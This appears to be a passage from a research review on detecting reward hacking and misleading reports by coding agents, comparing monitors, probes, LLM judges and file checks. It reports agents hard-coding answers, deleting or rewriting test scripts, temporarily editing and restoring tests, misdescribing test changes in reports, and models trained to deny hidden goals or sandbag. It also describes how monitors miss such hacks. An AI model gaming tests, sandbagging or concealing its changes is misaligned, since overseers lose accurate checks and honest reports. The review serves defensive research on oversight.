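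Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the replay problem by probing the models that gave the false answers. They trained eight models to pursue a hidden goal and then deny it. One of their probes separated the denials from honest answers with a median AUROC of 0.91. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards yes, also gave 0.91. All four kinds of probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64. The results show that a probe can respond to a false statement by the model being probed, but because the statements were staged denials of a goal, they don't show that it would respond to a misleading report about code.

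### When the agent admits the hack

*Truthgate* planned to analyze activations in its pilot, but the small Qwen model never hid a failure, so the analysis had no examples of concealment to use. In 23 of the 36 runs, all on projects with a contradictory test, the model admitted that the work was not done. In the other 13 it said that the work was done but disclosed the problem.

The pilot shows how easily a label based on actions can be mistaken for a label of lying. The first version of the prompt didn't forbid editing tests, and in nine runs the agent changed the contradictory test and then said "done". Judged by actions alone, all nine looked like false claims, but the reports mentioned the edits. At least one edit was described as fixing a typo in the test. *Truthgate* counts this as disclosure because the user learns that the test changed. A stricter judge could call it a misdescription,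 so the count of zero hidden failures depends on that choice.

The later studies used Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on programming problems from ImpossibleBench. Sonnet cheated in 39 of 180 runs, Opus in 5 of 180 and Haiku in 2 of 120. Every agent that passed did so by special-casing its program. The agents cheated 55 times in total, including runs in which the prompt announced a reviewer.

Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case during the task. But the runs ended as soon as the tests passed, and the agents mostly wrote no visible text, so there was hardly any report that could mislead. *Truthgate* then asked each agent for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports mentioned the special case.

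A judge based on Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. It did equally well when it read only the final reports, because the agents disclosed the hacks in them. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge can detect misleading reports. Fixed rules applied to the recorded actions and files caught 27 of the 55 cheats. Most of those they missed were special cases that didn't copy a value from the test.

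The record was more useful for actions that left no trace in the finished files. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored it with the next command. If Sonnet then reported "I did not change the tests", comparing the original and final test files would not show that the report was false.

The agents were asked in a way that encouraged disclosure, and a plain request for a summary might elicit less. The models also had little to gain by hiding a special case once the task was over. On the same benchmark family, a one-sentence instruction not to special-case tests reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. This helps users but leaves researchers with even fewer hacks to study, and none of the existing ones is concealed in a requested report.

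### Filling in the four cells

The table below lists the best direct evidence for monitors and probes in each of the four combinations of hack and report. "Empty" means that no study described here gives a catch rate or a false alarm rate for that combination.

| | Accurate final report | Misleading final report |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | Monitors: Truthgate's judge flagged 55 of 55 disclosed special cases. Probes: **empty**. | Monitors: **empty**, apart from individual cases. Probes: **empty**. |
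| No hack | Monitors: Truthgate's judge flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Probes: **empty** for coding reports. | Monitors: FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims, without separating out hacks. Probes: AgentDecept's caught 7 to 37 of 37 false reports, on office tasks. |

METR's monitors and the hack probe in *HACKTRACE* perform well on hacks, but their results don't separate concealed hacks from disclosed ones because the labels don't record whether the final report disclosed the hack. Some concealed hacks have been flagged. For example, the Transluce judge flagged a run in which an agent removed a test from `resume_test.go` and reported that the tests had been converted. This shows that a monitor can catch a misleading report, but not how many such reports it misses.

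Existing data could fill part of the top row for monitors. Someone could run a hack monitor and a report monitor on Ozer and Nti's cheating runs, which the judges had already sorted by how honestly the report described the code. A good hack monitor should flag the honest and misleading groups equally often, while a good report monitor should flag only the misleading group. Zhang's Transluce study applied separate rubrics for overselling and monitor evasion to the same sessions, so counting the sessions flagged by both rubrics or by only one would also help.

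Testing probes requires new data, because most of those runs come from commercial models, whose activations researchers usually can't access. The experiment outlined earlier for staged-lie probes could supply much of it if researchers also scored the activations at the final report. They should sometimes ask the agent only to "summarise your changes", because asking whether there is anything the user should know may leave no runs in which the agent conceals a hack. Reviewers would use the files to judge whether the agent hacked the tests, and what the agent had seen by then to judge whether its report was misleading, without seeing each other's labels.

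Four groups of runs would make it possible to separate a detector's response to the hack from its response to the report. Let C be its average score on concealed hacks, D on disclosed hacks, M on misleading reports about clean work, and H on honest work. Then

effect of the hack = ½[(D − H) + (C − M)]

effect of the misleading report = ½[(C − D) + (M − H)]

The effects of the hack and the misleading report always add up to C − H. Suppose a monitor's averages are C = 0.9, D = 0.8, M = 0.3 and H = 0.1. The difference between concealed hacks and honest work is then 0.8, of which the hack accounts for 0.65 and the misleading report for 0.15.

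For monitors, researchers could fill the cells more easily. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the record of the work fixed and changing only the report, with one version that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. A researcher could do the same with a deleted test, using one report that admits the deletion and another that omits it. Any change in the monitor's score would then come from the report. This wouldn't work as well for probes, because the agent would be processing a report it hadn't chosen to write.

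With 400 runs per cell, the difference between two catch rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The models in *Truthgate* disclosed every hack when asked, so if the model behaved the same way, concealed hacks would be the hardest to collect.

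## What disagreement among detectors reveals about the labels

Three detectors could return different verdicts on the leap-year run even if all of them worked correctly. A program that compares the test files before and after the run would flag the deletion of `test_leap_day`. A judge that reads only the finished date function would find a bug but no hack. A monitor that reads the final report would flag the claim "I fixed the leap-year bug", but it would flag nothing if the agent had admitted the deletion.

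When detectors disagree, one of them may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the detectors may be measuring different things. Most studies count any mismatch with the label as the detector's mistake, so its miss rate or false alarm rate includes label errors and differences in definition.

### What each pattern suggests

| Verdicts | If both are right | If one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hack detector flags the run, but a report monitor doesn't | The agent disclosed the hack | The report monitor missed an omission, or the "hack" was a legitimate repair |
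| A report monitor flags the run, but a hack detector doesn't | The agent oversold honest work | The hack detector missed special-casing or skipped work |
| A monitor that reads reasoning flags the run, but an action monitor doesn't | The agent considered a hack and didn't carry it out | The action monitor missed a hack that looks like ordinary code |
| An action monitor flags the run, but a monitor that reads reasoning doesn't | The monitors apply different rules about which changes are allowed | The agent's excuse misled one monitor, or the other lacked a valid explanation |

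Disagreements between a probe and a text monitor are harder to resolve. If only the probe flags a run, it may have detected something the text doesn't show, or it may be responding to something other than hacking. A reviewer also has no cited evidence to check.

### EvilGenie's three kinds of detector

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three kinds of detector with each other and with human review in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems, with ten minutes for each. It could edit all four files in its folder: the problem, a solution template, a list of test cases and the script that ran them.

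Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem. One problem accepts many pairs of numbers as answers, but for one input its tests accept only (20250126, 1).

The detectors worked as follows:

- **Held-out tests:** The researchers kept back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They treated a run as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one.
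- **File check:** A program flagged any edit to the test files and any deletion of them.
- **LLM judges:** Language models read the problem and the finished solution, then classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

A heuristic here is a program that handles some inputs properly and returns a guess for the rest, for example 0 for every large input. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

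On the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude hard-coded answers in three runs and Codex in one, while Gemini tampered with the test script in one. The table shows the main cases where the detectors disagreed.

| What the agent did | Held-out tests | File check | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an honest program that was too slow or missed an edge case (4 runs) | Flagged | Not flagged | Honest |
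| Wrote a heuristic that happened to fit all the tests (3 runs) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Misaligned |
| Hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests (at least 2 runs) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Hack |
| Solved the problem, then deleted the test script (5 or 6 runs) | Not flagged | Flagged | Misaligned |
| Rewrote the test script, although its solution was correct (1 run) | Not flagged | Flagged | Hack |

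The held-out tests were the weakest of the three. Across all 154 problems, 14 runs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest. The held-out tests also can't detect a hack that fails the visible tests, because the rule counts such a run as an honest failure.

The file check correctly detected changes to the files, but most of the changes it flagged were not hacks. Gemini deleted the script only after its solution had passed, so the deletion gained it nothing. It had probably learned in training to clean up its own test files. The rewritten script is harder to classify. Gemini blamed a failed test run on how the script handled input, but its edits also removed the time limit. The reviewers called the rewrite a hack even though the solution passed the original script.

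On unambiguous problems, the best judges made no mistakes on the runs by Codex and Claude, but those runs contained only four hacks. On the ambiguous problems, each of the seven judges missed at least two hacks. Both of GPT-5's misses came from a problem with a faulty test, which required a zero where the problem statement called for a positive number. The agents had written special code to satisfy that test. The judges never saw the test cases, so the special code could look like an honest mistake.

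GPT-5 also raised false alarms on a problem whose tests required an arbitrary number of decimal places. The agent had calculated the right answer and then looked up the expected format. A judge could reasonably call that hard-coding, and Gabor and colleagues describe nearly all of GPT-5's errors on ambiguous problems as debatable.

### Counting acts or outcomes

How a study counts edits like Gemini's can change its results. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight newer models on the nine ambiguous problems, with 360 runs in each condition. Some agents had a tool for reporting broken tests, some had a written policy against reward hacking, and some had both. Gomez counted a run as a hack if GPT-4o found hard-coded answers in the final code or if a test file had changed by the end of the run.

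Under this rule, which counts acts regardless of outcome, 85 of the runs with neither tool nor policy (23.6%) contained a hack: 50 had hard-coded answers and 35 had edited tests. But separate checks found that the final program was correct in 30 of the 35 runs with edited tests. Gomez published these results so that readers could also count by outcome. The right-hand column below leaves out test edits that accompanied a correct program.

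| Condition | Hacks, counting acts | Hacks, without edits alongside correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Both counts drop substantially from the first row to the last, but the benefit of adding the reporting tool to the policy depends on which count is used. The tool prevents nearly half of the remaining hacks when acts are counted, but the difference in the right-hand column is only four runs out of 360. The gap between models also shrinks over the four conditions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 37% to 17% while GPT-5.3 Codex, which never edited a test file, stays at 10%.

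An operator who relies on the tests to check later work should count every unauthorized test edit, because each one changes that check even if the current program is correct. But some of these edits may have been repairs, since the tests were faulty and agents in the "neither" condition had instructions to keep working until all tests passed, with no ban on changing the tests.

The two detectors in this study rarely agreed about test edits. Of the 95 runs with edited tests in the four conditions, GPT-4o classified 93 as legitimate or heuristic, a miss rate of 98% against the act label. But GPT-4o saw only the final code, which was correct in 70 of the 95 runs, so most of these "misses" result from its limited input.

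### Runs that nobody reviews

Disagreement among detectors draws attention to a run, but when every detector passes it, usually nobody looks at it again. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 cases because a detector had flagged something in them, and apart from some spot checks, they assumed the rest were clean. They report that, to their knowledge, GPT-5 missed no hacks on unambiguous problems, which in practice means that no other method found a hack GPT-5 had missed. A hack would count as an honest success if it passed the held-out tests, didn't change the test files and went undetected by every judge.

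Some hacks pass hidden tests. For *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark of GPU programs, two judges read 453 programs that had passed the hidden tests and appeared to run faster than the baseline. The audit confirmed that six of them were hacks.

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a standard example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unverified patients makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is, and worse at identifying healthy people.

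The same bias can affect MALT, since METR found some of its unprompted hacks by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". METR reviewed every hack it found, which removes false positives but can't add hacks that the searches missed. A run in which the agent writes "this hack should work" in its reasoning is more likely to end up in the dataset than one in which the agent doesn't mention hacking, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can use the same words to detect the hack. An action monitor can use them too if they appear in a code comment.

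MALT also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without reviewing them. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs, compared with 103 known unprompted hacks. The estimate covers every behaviour METR labels, including giving up early, so many of the 490 may not be hacks. But if one in five were, the number of unprompted hacks would almost double.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether their selection rules had missed any hacks. They had sent a run to the GPT-5.4 judge only if it passed the visible tests or changed them, and the solution was at least 20 characters long. They labelled everything else clean. They then ran the judge on a random sample of 1,000 skipped runs in which the agent could edit the tests, and found 104 hacks. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution. The length rule had therefore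 excluded some of the most blatant tampering in the dataset.

They then judged the affected groups in full, including failed attempts at hard-coding, and added 8,413 hacks to the original 25,860. The old labels had also skewed some detectors, which usually ranked emptied test files as less suspicious than honest failures. On these files, the self-report probe had an AUC of 0.20 and the set of simpler probes 0.16. The live probe, trained on the same labels, still reached 0.80.

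The Qwen3-8B monitor wasn't trained on either set of labels, so changing the labels affected only how it was scored. On runs with editable tests, its AUC rose from 0.540 to 0.672 with the change. Part of the rise may come from additional problems qualifying for the comparison, since each needs at least one hack and one clean run.

### How hidden hacks lower a perfect detector's score

Suppose a detector scores every real hack above every truly clean run. Suppose also that every run labelled as a hack is one, but 6% of the runs labelled clean are hacks too, and these score like the labelled hacks.

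To calculate the AUROC, compare a random labelled hack with a random run labelled clean. In 94% of pairs, the supposedly clean run really is clean, and the labelled hack scores higher. In the other 6%, both runs are hacks, and either is equally likely to score higher. So

AUROC = 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97

At a 5% false positive rate, the detector can flag only 5% of the runs labelled clean. The highest-scoring 6% of those runs are all mislabelled hacks, so every "false positive" is a real hack. The detector misses one in six of these mislabelled hacks and the same share of the labelled ones, which gives a catch rate of 5/6, or 83%.

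More generally, if a share m of the runs labelled clean are hidden hacks, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − m/2. At a false positive rate f, it catches a share f/m of the labelled hacks, or all of them if f is at least m.

| Hidden hacks among runs labelled clean | Measured AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% FPR | Hacks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.985 | 100% | 33% |
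| 6% | 0.970 | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.950 | 50% | 10% |

These results assume that hidden hacks score like labelled ones. If the 6% were all subtler, scoring below every labelled hack but above every clean run, the detector's measured performance would still be perfect. If they all scored above the labelled hacks, its AUROC would be 0.94 and it would catch none of the labelled hacks at a 5% false positive rate. Hidden hacks may usually be subtler than labelled ones, although the emptied test files were not.

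METR measured 0.96 and 87% for its best monitors, close to the 0.97 and 83%. Hidden hacks of this kind don't explain METR's scores, because METR calculated them only on runs that people had reviewed. Adding the 8,229 unreviewed runs would create the problem. Researchers might add them because setting a threshold at a very low false positive rate requires many clean runs, but hidden hacks distort those strict thresholds most.

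### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Since human review is slow, researchers often check one language model's labels against another's. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of 107,035 runs from earlier rounds of Jiang and colleagues' work. This agreement is good evidence against random mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

Raw agreement is also easy to achieve when hacks are rare. Two judges that each flag a random 2% of runs will agree on 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

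κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random judges score 0, while perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored 0.90, so chance explains little of their agreement.

Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that comes from shared evidence. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.87). Both read the same case file, which included the score on the hidden data, so a misleading file could have misled both. On a set of hard cases, the judges' shared verdict matched the human label in only 18 of 23.

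The two judges agreed least (κ = 0.52) on a task whose data contained nothing to learn. Agents often read the test answers there, but under the judges' instructions this was a hack only if the final solution used them. One judge found hacks in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. They may have differed on when reading the answers counted as using them.

Judges can also share errors because language models tend to find the same things difficult. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

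k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors. Neither result comes from detecting hacks in code, so the right correlation for that task could be higher or lower.

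A judge can also share errors with the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have made the same mistake. If a judge misreads a specification in the same way the coding agent did, it would accept the agent's faulty program.

Dropped cases can affect agreement too. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of agent reliability, used four judges on 3,000 runs, but only 2,272 received scores from all four because some model providers refused the rest. If the refused runs looked more alarming than average, the agreement figures leave out many of the runs that matter most.

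Human labellers also disagree with each other. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which covers tasks outside coding, two people agreed on 93% of the items they labelled, and the judges agreed with them 88% of the time. A detector that matched one person's labels exactly would be marked wrong on 7% of items if scored against the other's.

### Separating detector errors from label errors

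Instead of asking whether a run is a "hack", a better labelling procedure would record separately whether the agent changed, bypassed or special-cased a test, whether the user had allowed it, whether the final program solves the task, and whether the agent's report discloses what happened. Researchers could then use these answers to label acts, outcomes or misleading reports, and score each detector only on the label it is meant to predict.

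Next, the researchers would run every detector, freeze the scores and group the runs by which detectors flagged them. They would draw a random sample from every group, including the runs that no detector flagged. Two reviewers would label each sampled run independently, without knowing its group or its existing label. The reviewers would need the original tests and the full list of commands as well as the final files, because an agent can edit a test and then restore it.

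The sample of unflagged runs shows how many hacks all the detectors missed. Suppose the detectors flag 400 of 10,000 runs, and review confirms 200 hacks. If the researchers stopped there, the detectors together would appear to catch everything. Now suppose they also review 500 of the 9,600 unflagged runs and find 5 hacks. The estimated number of missed hacks is

5/500 × 9,600 = 96

so the detectors together caught 200 of about 296 hacks, or 68%. With only five missed hacks in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 87%. Corrections for verification bias are unreliable in exactly this situation, as the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found for medical tests with few known misses.

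In a blind human audit of 305 runs, Jiang and colleagues included 30 that a rule had labeled clean without a judge. The annotator confirmed all 30 labels, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The larger sample of runs that skipped the judge was more informative, with 5 hacks among 901 runs, or about 0.6%, after the researchers had fixed the emptied test files.

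The reviewers' answers then help sort the disagreements. If both reviewers contradict the existing label, the label is probably wrong. If both support it and a detector designed to predict that label gives a different answer, the detector is probably wrong. If the reviewers disagree with each other, the task or the definition may be unclear, and the run belongs in a separate category.

Two studies have sorted disagreements in a similar way. Gomez had one model write programs to check the agents' solutions and a second model derive the same rules independently. The second model's checks conflicted with the recorded result in 24 of 424 disputed runs. Ten of these conflicts came from an outdated results file. In the other 14, the solution was correct but the study had withheld credit because GPT-4o flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious. In the human audit by Jiang and colleagues, the annotator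 disagreed with the label in nine runs. Two were judge errors, five were test edits that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts, and two were borderline special-casing. Across both studies, at least 19 of the 33 disagreements were about what the labels should count, and 12 were label errors.

Gomez's check also couldn't expose mistakes shared by the first model's checks and the original tests, because it covered only runs in which the two disagreed.

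When reviewers find a label error, the researchers should correct every run of the same kind, as Jiang and colleagues did by judging all 4,292 runs in the family with emptied test files. Correcting only the runs in which a favoured detector disagreed with the label would bias the labels towards that detector and raise its score. Finally, the researchers should score the frozen detectors against both the old and the new labels on the same runs, so that any change in a detector's score comes from the labels.
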